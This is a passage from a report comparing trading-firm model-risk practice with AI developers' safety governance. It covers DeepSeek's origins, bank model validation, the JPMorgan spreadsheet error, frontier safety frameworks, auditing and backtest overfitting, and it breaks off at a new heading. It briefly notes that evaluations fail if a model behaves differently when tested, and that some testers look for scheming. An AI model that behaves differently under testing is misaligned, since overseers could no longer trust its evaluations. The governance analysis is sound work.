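# How trading-firm practices in model risk and secrecy carry over to frontier AI developers

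## Trading firms that build AI models, and how their habits could spread

A quantitative trading firm uses statistical models to buy and sell shares, futures and other securities, with little human judgement on any single trade. Some of these firms, or their founders, now also build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer and whose cheap, capable models set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Trading firms have decades of experience with models that are often wrong and can lose a fortune in minutes, so they test strategies on past data, limit what a program may do, and keep ways of stopping it. They also tell outsiders as little as possible. AI developers face a related problem and have had less time to learn how to handle it. It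 is unclear which of these habits carry over when trading firms' money and people move into AI, or whom the habits protect there.

Trading firms publish little about their controls, so outsiders learn about them mostly from regulators' enforcement orders, court filings and occasional interviews. The orders and filings concern firms where something went wrong, and founders choose what to reveal in interviews.

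### What these firms do, and whose money they risk

Researchers at a quantitative firm gather data, mostly prices and orders, and look for patterns that predict how prices will move next. They test a trading strategy based on a pattern by running it on past data, which is called a backtest. If the strategy would have made money after costs, the firm has a program trade it with a little capital at first, then more. Staff watch the results and retire the strategy when the pattern weakens.

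Trading firms look for tiny advantages. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a price correctly 51% of the time, and the firm wins or loses one dollar on each prediction. The expected gain per prediction is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 dollars, with a standard deviation of about one dollar. Over 10,000 independent predictions, the standard error of the average gain is 1/√10,000 = 0.01 dollars, so the expected gain is only two standard errors above zero. A researcher who tries a few hundred worthless ideas will find several that look this good by luck. The New York trading firm Jane Street warns applicants on its recruiting page, *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, that market data are mostly noise, that their structure shifts with pandemics, elections and new regulations, and that the firm's own trades alter the data it is trying to model. These difficulties are why the industry worries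 about model risk, the chance of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong model or on the wrong use of a sound one.

The rules a firm must follow depend mainly on whose money it puts at risk. A proprietary trading firm, such as Jane Street or Hudson River Trading, trades with its owners' capital. It has no clients to protect, so regulators worry mainly about what its orders could do to the market. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange (many trading firms are registered brokers) must run pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market.

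High-Flyer is a hedge fund, a firm that trades with clients' money for a fee and usually a share of the profit. Hedge fund managers generally need a licence or registration, owe duties to their clients and must not mislead them about how their investments are performing or how the models work.

Banks trade too, but they also hold state-insured deposits, and one bank's failure can cause others to fail. Supervisors therefore require banks to hold capital against losses, and examine how they build, check and document their models. In the United States, the Volcker Rule, part of the legislation that followed the 2008 financial crisis, also bars banks from most trading on their own account.

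Regulators wrote the most detailed guidance on model risk for banks, but the move from trading into AI has come from hedge funds and their founders. When a hedge fund or proprietary trading firm checks its models as strictly as a bank must, it does so largely because bad models lose it money. It may not have that motive in a business where a bad model mainly harms other people.

### From High-Flyer to DeepSeek

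Liang Wenfeng studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, after trying AI in several other fields. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang's first public interview, the journalist Lily Yu (2023) observed that nearly all of China's leading quantitative funds had founders who had worked at American or European hedge funds. High-Flyer had a local team instead, and Liang told her that its core members, including himself, started with no experience of quantitative trading.

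High-Flyer began using machine learning early, to predict market trends and help choose investments (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*), and set up a separate AI company in 2019. By 2021 the fund managed 100 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion at the time, and was building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia processors. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for purely quantitative investing. The rest were for research, some of it on whether one concise model could describe a whole financial market. A business partner later recalled him as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" whom nobody took seriously when he talked about the cluster.

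In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would build large AI models, and in May it named the new company DeepSeek. Liang made it a separate company because the work had no direct connection with finance, though High-Flyer lent it staff and paid for its research. Its aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. Liang said his motive was curiosity, and told Yu, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't." He suggested that human thought may essentially be a process in language, in which case a language model might develop into something like a human mind, and he wanted to find out whether this was true.

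He also said that High-Flyer hired for ability over experience and filled its core technical posts mainly with people no more than two years out of university. The firm set no performance targets. It also didn't write down its corporate culture, because he thought anything written down would "get in the way of innovation". Employees were expected to learn the culture from how their managers made decisions when problems came up.

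When Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, DeepSeek worked in much the same way. Liang called it entirely bottom-up. There was no cap on the chips or colleagues anyone could call on, and a researcher with an idea could take chips from the training cluster without approval. Once an idea showed promise, management gave it more resources. His example was multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. The redesign cut that part's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. One young researcher thought of it after surveying the existing variants, and a team then spent months making it work.

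Trading firms guard their strategies closely because a strategy loses its value when rivals copy it. DeepSeek evidently did not carry this habit over from trading. It publishes its methods and releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and which it cannot then withdraw. Liang argued that secrecy gives only a short lead in a fast-moving field, that the real asset is a team able to keep inventing, and that good engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work.

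Liang said the research culture did carry over, with its young hires, loose hierarchy and few rules. None of these is a risk control, and a dislike of written rules conflicts with model risk management, which depends on records of what a model is for, who tested it and who approved a change. But it would be unfair to read too much into this, because letting researchers start experiments without asking is very different from letting them alter a model that millions of people are using. A trading firm can give its researchers freedom because hard checks stand between their work and the live market. Liang was also talking to a business magazine when he needed recruits. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that translated Yu's second interview into English, noted that DeepSeek's mission statement was about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and, unlike those of earlier AGI companies, left out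 safety and the stakes for humanity. A mission statement is weak evidence of how engineers work, but this one is consistent with the rest of what Liang said.

High-Flyer has kept trading. It managed more than 70 billion yuan at the start of 2026, and its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026). Liang therefore controls both a regulated fund and an AI developer, although DeepSeek has also raised money elsewhere since 2026.

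### Ubiquant's institute and Cosmic Dawn

Shen and Ranganathan, in *After DeepSeek, Chinese fund managers beat High-Flyer’s path to AI*, reported for Reuters on an AI arms race among other Chinese fund managers, whose aim is to manage funds better. Far fewer have tried to build models for wider use. Caixin Global's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) names High-Flyer and Ubiquant as firms that work on pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. Others adapt existing models to a single field, as the fund manager Renaissance Era has done in biomedicine.

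Ubiquant, founded in 2012, manages about 80 billion yuan for institutions and wealthy individuals. Members of its founding team set up a research institute, IQuest Research, which released a family of coding models on 1 January 2026, according to the model-sharing platform ModelScope (2026). Ubiquant's list of company milestones does not include the institute. The documented link is therefore through members of the founding team, and it is unclear how much of the fund's money, staff or computing power went into the models.

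The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the institute's team trained the models from scratch, first on general web text and then on code, using millions of processor-hours. Much of the training data shows how software changes. Each example combines an earlier state of a project, an edit somebody made and the resulting state. The team took the starting points from the middle of a project's life, when the code has settled but work has not yet dwindled to small repairs. In a later stage, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its programs passed their tests. The models range from 7 billion to 40 billion parameters, and the institute also released the intermediate versions from each stage of training so that other researchers can study how the abilities developed.

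This makes the institute a developer in its own right, though hardly a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. In the notes that accompany the download, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family Update*, the institute calls the models research prototypes that are worse than the best commercial models at following instructions and limited on long tasks. It reports that they solve 76.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software. This figure replaced a higher one after a correction. The institute also tells users to check generated code in an isolated environment before relying on it, which leaves that part of the checking to them.

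Cosmic Dawn's founder, Feng Ji, has a doctorate in machine learning and runs Baiont Quant, a Chinese hedge fund with about $4 billion and some 70 employees. *百亿级量化私募设立AGI公司*, a notice of the company's launch in July 2026 on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports Feng as saying that he had tried to staff Baiont only with AI specialists and treat investing as a pure AI problem. He now wanted to apply the same technology and experience to harder problems elsewhere. The stated goal is AGI, in three steps: an operating system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), then thousands of agents working on one objective, then a network linking intelligent systems around the world. *中国量化大佬转身押注AGI，复刻DeepSeek创业路径* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Feng also said Cosmic Dawn would not train base models from scratch the way DeepSeek and OpenAI do. It would begin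 with techniques for getting more out of a model while it runs and for letting it keep learning.

Cosmic Dawn's first product is an operating system meant to govern which files an AI agent may open, how it uses memory and what it has permission to do, with safeguards against an agent that exceeds its authority. These controls resemble the pre-trade limits used at trading firms. Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports that the company aims to release the system's core by the end of the year. It also quotes Tian Feng, a former head of Alibaba Cloud's research institute, who cautioned that Cosmic Dawn had published neither code nor performance figures, so outsiders could not yet judge how distinctive the technology was. Investors had valued the company at about two billion yuan ($300 million), and they funded it before it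 had a team.

### Large models that never leave the firm

Jane Street, Hudson River Trading, the London firm XTX Markets and the Dutch firm Optiver all train AI models to forecast prices and choose trades. Size alone does not make such firms AI developers as this report uses the term. Jane Street invites recruits to think of it as a research lab with a trading desk attached. It owns tens of thousands of high-end processors, designs its own neural networks and borrows freely from published research on language models. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reported in October 2026 that the other three firms also run dedicated AI research operations.

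The public never queries a trading model or downloads its parameters. The model affects the outside world only through orders on an exchange, which the firm, its broker and the exchange can each check. A burst of mistaken orders can still move prices for everyone, but those orders pass through one closely watched channel. By contrast, DeepSeek's models reach people through a great many applications, many of them on machines that DeepSeek does not control. A safeguard may work well at Jane Street largely because the model acts only through that one channel.

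### How a practice gets from one industry to the other

Habits spread most directly through common ownership, because the same person decides how both organisations run. High-Flyer's hiring rules and its aversion to hierarchy reached DeepSeek this way. Practices can also spread from an AI company to a trading firm. Feng plans to install Cosmic Dawn's operating system throughout Baiont, starting with investment research, so controls designed for AI agents may end up governing parts of a hedge fund. But owners choose which habits to carry over, and the ones they are proudest of may not prevent accidents.

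People who change jobs also carry habits with them. Several employees of Hudson River Trading have gone to OpenAI, and researchers from Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund, have joined Anthropic. Former Google DeepMind scientists have moved the other way, to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. The two industries are bidding for the same people, mostly researchers, and Hedgeweek cites recruiters' estimates that a new machine-learning PhD earns $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year at a trading firm. A researcher who has spent years watching strategies with good backtests fail in live trading may well bring a useful suspicion of good test scores, but is less likely to establish a risk department or have the authority to halt a product launch.

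Investment looks like a third route, and probably the weakest. Jane Street was among the buyers in 2024 when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A shareholder can ask questions, and a large one can sometimes win a seat on the board. But a minority stake gives no power over who reviews a model or who may change it, and a trading firm may buy shares in an AI company only for the financial return.

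The last route is through regulators, who can copy a financial rule and apply it to AI developers. It is the only route that can bind a developer with no connection to trading, and the only one that does not depend on anyone's good habits. But regulators must act deliberately, because financial rules apply to the business of handling money and do not carry over when a founder starts a new venture. For example, Ubiquant's Hong Kong affiliate is licensed by the territory's securities regulator as a hedge fund manager, according to the SBAI (2026), a standards body for the hedge fund industry. Such a licence covers fund management and would not apply to a research institute that releases programming models, even if the same people had founded it.

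Practices borrowed from trading firms would add to policies that several leading AI developers already have. These published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The typical framework covers a few capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks or automating AI research itself. For each capability, the developer sets a threshold and commits to testing new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add protections before going further: tighter security around the model's parameters, filters on what users can obtain, or a delay to the release. Most frameworks also specify who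 inside the company makes the decision.

Such a policy addresses the risk that a model works well for the wrong person or towards the wrong goal, whereas model risk in finance is mainly the risk that the model is wrong. Methods for catching errors may therefore do little about dangerous capabilities, though managing either risk involves many of the same safeguards, including independent testers, thresholds fixed in advance and someone with the power to stop a release.

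Two questions are worth asking about any practice that might spread to AI developers: does it protect the firm, outsiders, or both, and would it still work there? A pre-trade limit protects the firm from a ruinous loss and other traders from a disorderly market, whereas a secret strategy benefits only the firm. Trading firms learn within days that a model has failed, because they lose money. An AI developer may find out months later, from people outside the company, and the failure may have harmed someone else.

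## Independent model validation

For fifteen years, American banks followed the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, when checking their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both cover model validation, in which people, ideally not those who built the model, check whether it works as intended and where it fails.

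### One model, from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a bank's trading desk builds a model to estimate its daily value-at-risk. At the 99% level, this is the amount that the day's loss should exceed on about one trading day in a hundred. Managers use the estimate to decide how much risk the desk may take, so an estimate that is too low lets the desk take more risk than the bank intends.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a record of the models it uses or is developing. The builders write a statement of purpose, which in this case might be to set daily limits on a portfolio of corporate bonds. The statement matters because even an accurate model can do harm when used for a job it was not built for. If the desk later wants to use the model on loans that seldom trade, the bank should analyse it again for that use.

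Next the bank rates the model's materiality, based on how much depends on its output and how important its purpose is. A model that sets limits on a large portfolio rates high and gets a thorough review. If a model hardly matters, the bank may just keep it on the list and watch for changes in how people use it. The bank also considers how complex the model is, how many assumptions it needs and how good its data are.

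The reviewer then checks whether the model's design makes sense, which regulators call evaluating its conceptual soundness. The builders may have assumed that bonds from different industries fall in price independently, when in a crisis they fall together, or their data may cover five calm years and no crash. Where theory is little help, the reviewer can compare the model with an alternative or use techniques that show which inputs most affect its results.

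Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. Over 250 trading days, a correct 99% model should produce about 2.5 days on which the loss exceeds the estimate. If such days were independent, a correct model would produce nine or more only about one time in a thousand. A reviewer who counted nine would not reject the model on this figure alone, because bad days tend to cluster, but the builders would need to explain the result. Backtests are one form of this analysis, and they are informative only if the builders have not already tried dozens of versions on the same data.

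The bank can approve the model with limits on its use, for example only for bonds that trade every day, or only with a margin added to each estimate. Validation normally comes before first use. When the business cannot wait, the Federal Reserve and other regulators accept earlier use if the bank warns the people relying on the model and either restricts it or monitors it more closely. The bank keeps monitoring the model after approval because markets and products change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked banks to review every model at least once a year, and noted that validation is especially valuable in calm times, when risk estimates tend to become more optimistic. The 2026 text lets the bank decide how often to review its models.

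### What makes a reviewer effective

Regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. In the example, expertise means knowing enough about bonds and statistics to find the bad assumption. Independence means that the reviewer's pay and promotion don't depend on the model's approval. Standing means that the desk must fix the fault before it trades on the model. The Federal Reserve listed much the same conditions in 2011 as competence, incentives and influence. A review that lacks any of these is worth little. For example, the desk can ignore an expert who has no standing.

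The two documents differ on how a bank should secure independence. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally staff who had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. If the builders did some of the testing themselves, an independent party had to review it critically. The 2026 text keeps independence as a condition of effective challenge, but the regulators add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on organisational structure. A sensible argument for this is that a separate department can be slow and too far from the work to understand it. However, an outsider can verify a reporting line in an afternoon, but would have to redo some of the review to judge its rigour.

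SR 26-2 also has less legal force and a narrower scope. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old rules suited language models badly but objects that the regulators put nothing in their place. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test such systems, and notes that the Government Accountability Office had found SR 11-7 to be in effect a rule.

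In both documents, model risk is mainly a risk to the bank. The 2011 text mentions financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, and the 2026 text defines the risk as adverse financial consequences. An accurate, profitable model could therefore pass validation even if it harmed people outside the bank. An AI developer could copy the procedure almost word for word and still miss the failures that worry the public most, unless it also changed its definition of failure.

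### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new value-at-risk model for a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London ran the portfolio for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had been breaching its risk limit. The new model roughly halved the office's reported risk, bringing it back under the limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

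JPMorgan's own inquiry, which the bank published in January 2013, found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so each change came out half as large as it should have been, and the model understated how far the portfolio's value could swing.

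The bank's model validation group reviewed this model and noticed that manual spreadsheets could introduce errors. The group approved it anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but nobody made sure that it did. The group also required only limited backtesting. The inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the office had rushed the review.

These reviewers knew enough to spot the weakness, and they worked outside the trading office. But they let the model be approved before it was fixed, so they failed on standing. JPMorgan had its own money at risk, yet it went through the validation steps and still missed a mistake that a patient reader of one spreadsheet would have found. The case doesn't show that validation is useless, because errors that validators catch before launch rarely make the news.

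### Firms that validate by choice

Neither document applies to hedge funds or proprietary trading firms. These firms validate their models by choice, or because another duty makes it prudent. But the duties of fund managers and brokers don't include step-by-step instructions like those for banks.

Little is on record about what these firms do in practice. Neither Liang Wenfeng, in his interviews, nor Jane Street, on its recruiting page, says who may reject a colleague's model.

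The usual route from backtest to live trading includes a form of outcomes analysis, because the firm can compare forecasts with results every day. Market results don't depend on who built the model, so they provide some of the independence that a bank has to create with a separate department. But daily comparison works poorly for rare losses. A strategy that earns a little on most days and loses heavily once in ten years may look excellent for nine of them, and its builders collect bonuses throughout that time. A second team might catch the problem by examining the design, but it is unclear how many trading firms have one.

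An AI developer founded by a trading firm may not inherit bank-style validation, because the parent firm may never have had it and may have relied on its profits and losses instead.

### The same steps for a general-purpose model

The first step, taking inventory, is already difficult for a general-purpose AI model. Its developer can list the versions it has trained, but not everything customers have built on them, and it cannot count the copies of an open-weight model. Agents add a further difficulty, according to the American Banker piece. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner and a validator, but agents often work in networks, using one another's outputs as inputs, so a mistake can spread far before anyone knows its source.

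The statement of purpose carries over less well, because people use the same model to draft letters, check contracts and repair software, and its developer learns of many uses only after release. Some developers start instead from what the model might help to bring about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework, lists biological or chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI itself. For each, OpenAI describes how severe harm could come about and chooses tests to match. This limits the testing to a finite list, but leaves other harms to other teams and policies. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

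Rating models by materiality carries over better. OpenAI calls a capability High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Unlike a bank, OpenAI is rating the danger to outsiders. Its threshold for severe harm is high, at thousands of people dead or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company meets Californian and European requirements, has a much lower threshold. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

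Conceptual soundness is harder to assess. A reviewer can ask whether it is reasonable to assume that bonds fall in price independently, but nobody wrote down the assumptions inside a language model. Its billions of parameters come from training, and no theory predicts from them how it will respond to a new request. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that most evaluations look only at what a model does, without explaining why. These evaluations would become unreliable if a model learned to behave differently during testing. Where theory is of little use, the bank regulators suggest comparing a model with others and using methods to interpret how it reaches its results. AI developers do both, but neither yet gives a reviewer the kind of reason to trust a design that a good theory would.

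Outcomes analysis requires an outcome to compare with the model's output. Coding tasks often provide one, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Legal advice is harder to check, since experts may disagree about whether it was good. Nobody wants to observe catastrophic misuse even once, so testers measure proxies, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and then turns to experts and laboratory studies when it wants firmer evidence. In its later document, OpenAI adds that such tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not prove the model has it. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

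A model can pass every test and still give harmful answers after release. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get a harmful answer, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 failed attempts, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and a million such attempts by the public could still succeed about 300 times. This bound holds only if the public's attempts resemble the testers', and people who want to get round a safeguard will look for whatever the testers did not try.

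A language model's abilities also depend on its instructions, the tools it can use and how long it may work. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to make the same model perform better. A bank's validators would consider a review unfinished if it established only a minimum level of risk.

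Some bankers have met the same problem as buyers of AI. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026) drew on experience managing model risk at Citigroup to argue that SR 11-7 assumes a model has a bounded use and stable parameters, and that a reviewer can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. An agent that adapts as it works may change materially between reviews even if no one has formally rebuilt it. Sharma wanted to keep independent validation and effective challenge, and to add continuous monitoring and controls on use. Two months later, regulators left such systems out of their guidance.

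Approval with limits, followed by monitoring, works reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can filter requests, restrict customers and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can only ask users to respect the limits. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons, which is close to what a bank's validator would write.

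### Who reviews models at AI developers

Effective challenge is more likely to carry over than most of the steps because it doesn't require a single purpose or an agreed outcome. Leading developers publish system cards, bring in outside testers and maintain internal review bodies, and these practices might provide effective challenge.

A system card is a report, published with a new model, on the tests the developer ran and their results. Outside experts can criticise it, but the developer chooses what it includes and has usually decided to release the model before they read it.

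Outside testers often have the expertise to evaluate frontier models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) mentions METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which assesses skill at cyberattacks. Their independence is less certain. For the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven outside experts graded nine developers. They found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered their testers payment, and others disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. OpenAI also acknowledged that outside testing finished only after a period of broad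 internal use.

These testers can report a problem but cannot delay a release. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards for each model the framework covers and recommends what to do. The Future of Life Institute notes that the group judged one version of GPT-5 to have reached the High threshold, which required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before release. But the company's leadership can override the group, and the institute recommends removing this power.

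OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive, or a designee, responsible for every final decision. That person can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the group's members serve one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

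This defence is reasonable up to a point, since neither bank document requires validators to have a veto and somebody has to make the final decision. But the same leadership appoints the members and the chair, decides each year whether to keep them, can act without them and accepts whatever risk remains. This combination of powers is a weakness because it gives reviewers good reason to disagree sparingly. The board is a safeguard only if it hears about the disagreements. It helps that OpenAI records the group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary.

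The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. In its framework, Google DeepMind describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalation. It releases a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that body, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is expert, independent and powerful.

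Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, but the chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The officer also implements the policy, and so partly reviews their own work. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors, receive the decision and the risk report behind it, but the institute found it unclear whether they could veto the decision. Both must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose a greater risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. An outside reviewer must examine the substance of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version. That examination produces only recommendations,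 but it is the closest equivalent to a bank's model validation at any of these companies.

Meta's Chief AI Officer both oversees the evaluation process and approves releases. xAI does not say who approves its releases, and DeepSeek has published no framework.

The institute relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers, which it could not verify, and it warns that its assessment may undervalue safety culture. A developer with fierce internal critics but a vague policy would score badly. A developer could also score well on its documents despite weak internal challenge, since JPMorgan's validation group would have looked respectable on paper.

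### Three lines of defence

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that AI developers adapt the wider structure in which banks place their validators. This model became popular after the 2008 financial crisis. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and are responsible for its risks. In the second line, specialists in risk, law and compliance help them and challenge their work. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board rather than to management. At an AI developer, the first line would be the research and product teams. Someone like a chief risk officer would lead the second, and a head of internal audit the third.

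The board needs its own auditors because most directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board that a new model is safe enough to release, and an auditor can add that the tests behind this claim were poor. Tests might be poor, according to Schuett, because developers may not test for some capabilities, laboratory results may not hold in the outside world, and the people who run the tests often built the model. Staff who want a release might also follow the letter of a safety framework without asking whether the safeguards work. Auditors could discover this by attending meetings and interviewing those involved.

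The idea is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland put the figure at 96% for financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is slightly better, though some of it is weak. One survey of 37 chief auditors in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but an audit might reassure people without reducing the risk.

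Critics of the three-lines-of-defense model say that the first line is rewarded for taking risks, and that the second is often too close to the first or too inexpert to challenge it, and may see only what the first chooses to show. They add that when so many people are in charge of risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it. JPMorgan's validators fit the critics' description of the second line well, since they accepted a promise of later repairs from the office whose model they were reviewing. The American Banker piece makes the same complaint about Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit, which existed on paper but were built to confirm decisions rather than challenge them.

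Schuett accepts most of these criticisms and answers that they concern how companies set up the three lines model. Auditors can fall under management's influence, few people know both auditing and AI, and reviews can delay a release by weeks or months. He therefore also wants outside auditors, and eventually regulation, because developers should not assess their own work. This is fair, but if the three lines depend on who runs them and how they are set up, they are not much of a safeguard by themselves, and a developer could adopt them mainly to look responsible.

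By mid-2026 the leading developers had adopted only parts of the scheme. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework calls for independent audits of its security controls, and Anthropic's yearly review covers procedure. European regulators have begun to expect someone to give the board this kind of assurance.

According to Gomez and colleagues, such auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, because people discover new ways to get around its safeguards and major releases arrive roughly every 110 days. Audits of decision-making cost less, hardly delay a release and produce findings that stay current for longer. Gomez and colleagues suggest a permanent chief auditor who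 brings in outside specialists, only a few of whom would have access to the most sensitive information.

A developer under pressure will be tempted to stop at the cheapest kind of audit, an audit of decision-making, which is also the kind most likely to turn into paperwork. Such an audit at JPMorgan in early 2012 would have found a validation group, a signed approval and a plan for improvements, but finding the faulty formula required opening the spreadsheet. The equivalent at an AI developer is to rerun the evaluations on the model itself, which requires scarce expertise and access to some of the company's most closely guarded assets.

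## Backtests and benchmark scores

Comparing a model's output with outcomes helps only if the test is sound, and trading firms have long experience with backtests that make strategies look better than they are. A firm can mislead itself by trying so many strategies that the best one looks good by luck, or by letting the test use information that nobody had at the time. AI developers can make both mistakes with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they score their models.

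### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe asset's return, such as that of Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

A backtest only estimates this ratio. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, and an estimate from *T* years of data has a standard error of about 1/√*T*, or about 0.45 for five years. A single worthless strategy will therefore show a ratio above 1 in a five-year backtest only about one time in eighty.

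Researchers seldom stop at one strategy. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, pointed out that computers now let analysts backtest millions of them. If *N* worthless strategies have independent results, the best of them should have an estimated Sharpe ratio of about

*s*[(1 − *g*)*Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *gZ*(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here *s* is the spread of the estimates, *g* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For 100 strategies, the two values of *Z* are 2.33 and 2.68, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. Multiplying by an *s* of 0.45 gives 1.1. A researcher who tests 100 worthless strategies on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio near 1.1, which many investors would consider good. Ten strategies would give about 0.7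 and a thousand about 1.5, so most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen attempts.

Bailey and López de Prado's remedy, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares the winner with this expected best instead of with zero. The researcher subtracts the expected best from the observed ratio, divides by the standard error and converts the result into a confidence level. The standard error accounts for returns that are lopsided or have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

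Suppose that correction is left out and the best of the 100 strategies has a ratio of 1.5. This is more than three standard errors above zero, which looks close to certain, but only about 0.8 standard errors above the expected best, which lowers the confidence to about 80%. The strategy would need a ratio of nearly 1.9 to reach the usual 95%.

The weak point of the calculation is *N*, the number of trials. A hundred variations on one idea amount to far fewer than a hundred independent trials, and Wikipedia's *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* describes López de Prado's proposal to group similar trials when estimating the effective number. A researcher who discards failed attempts without recording them cannot do the calculation, and neither can an investor who sees only the best result. A trading firm at least has a reason to keep an honest count for its own use, since it will lose money if it trades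 on a result that was luck.

### Information from the future

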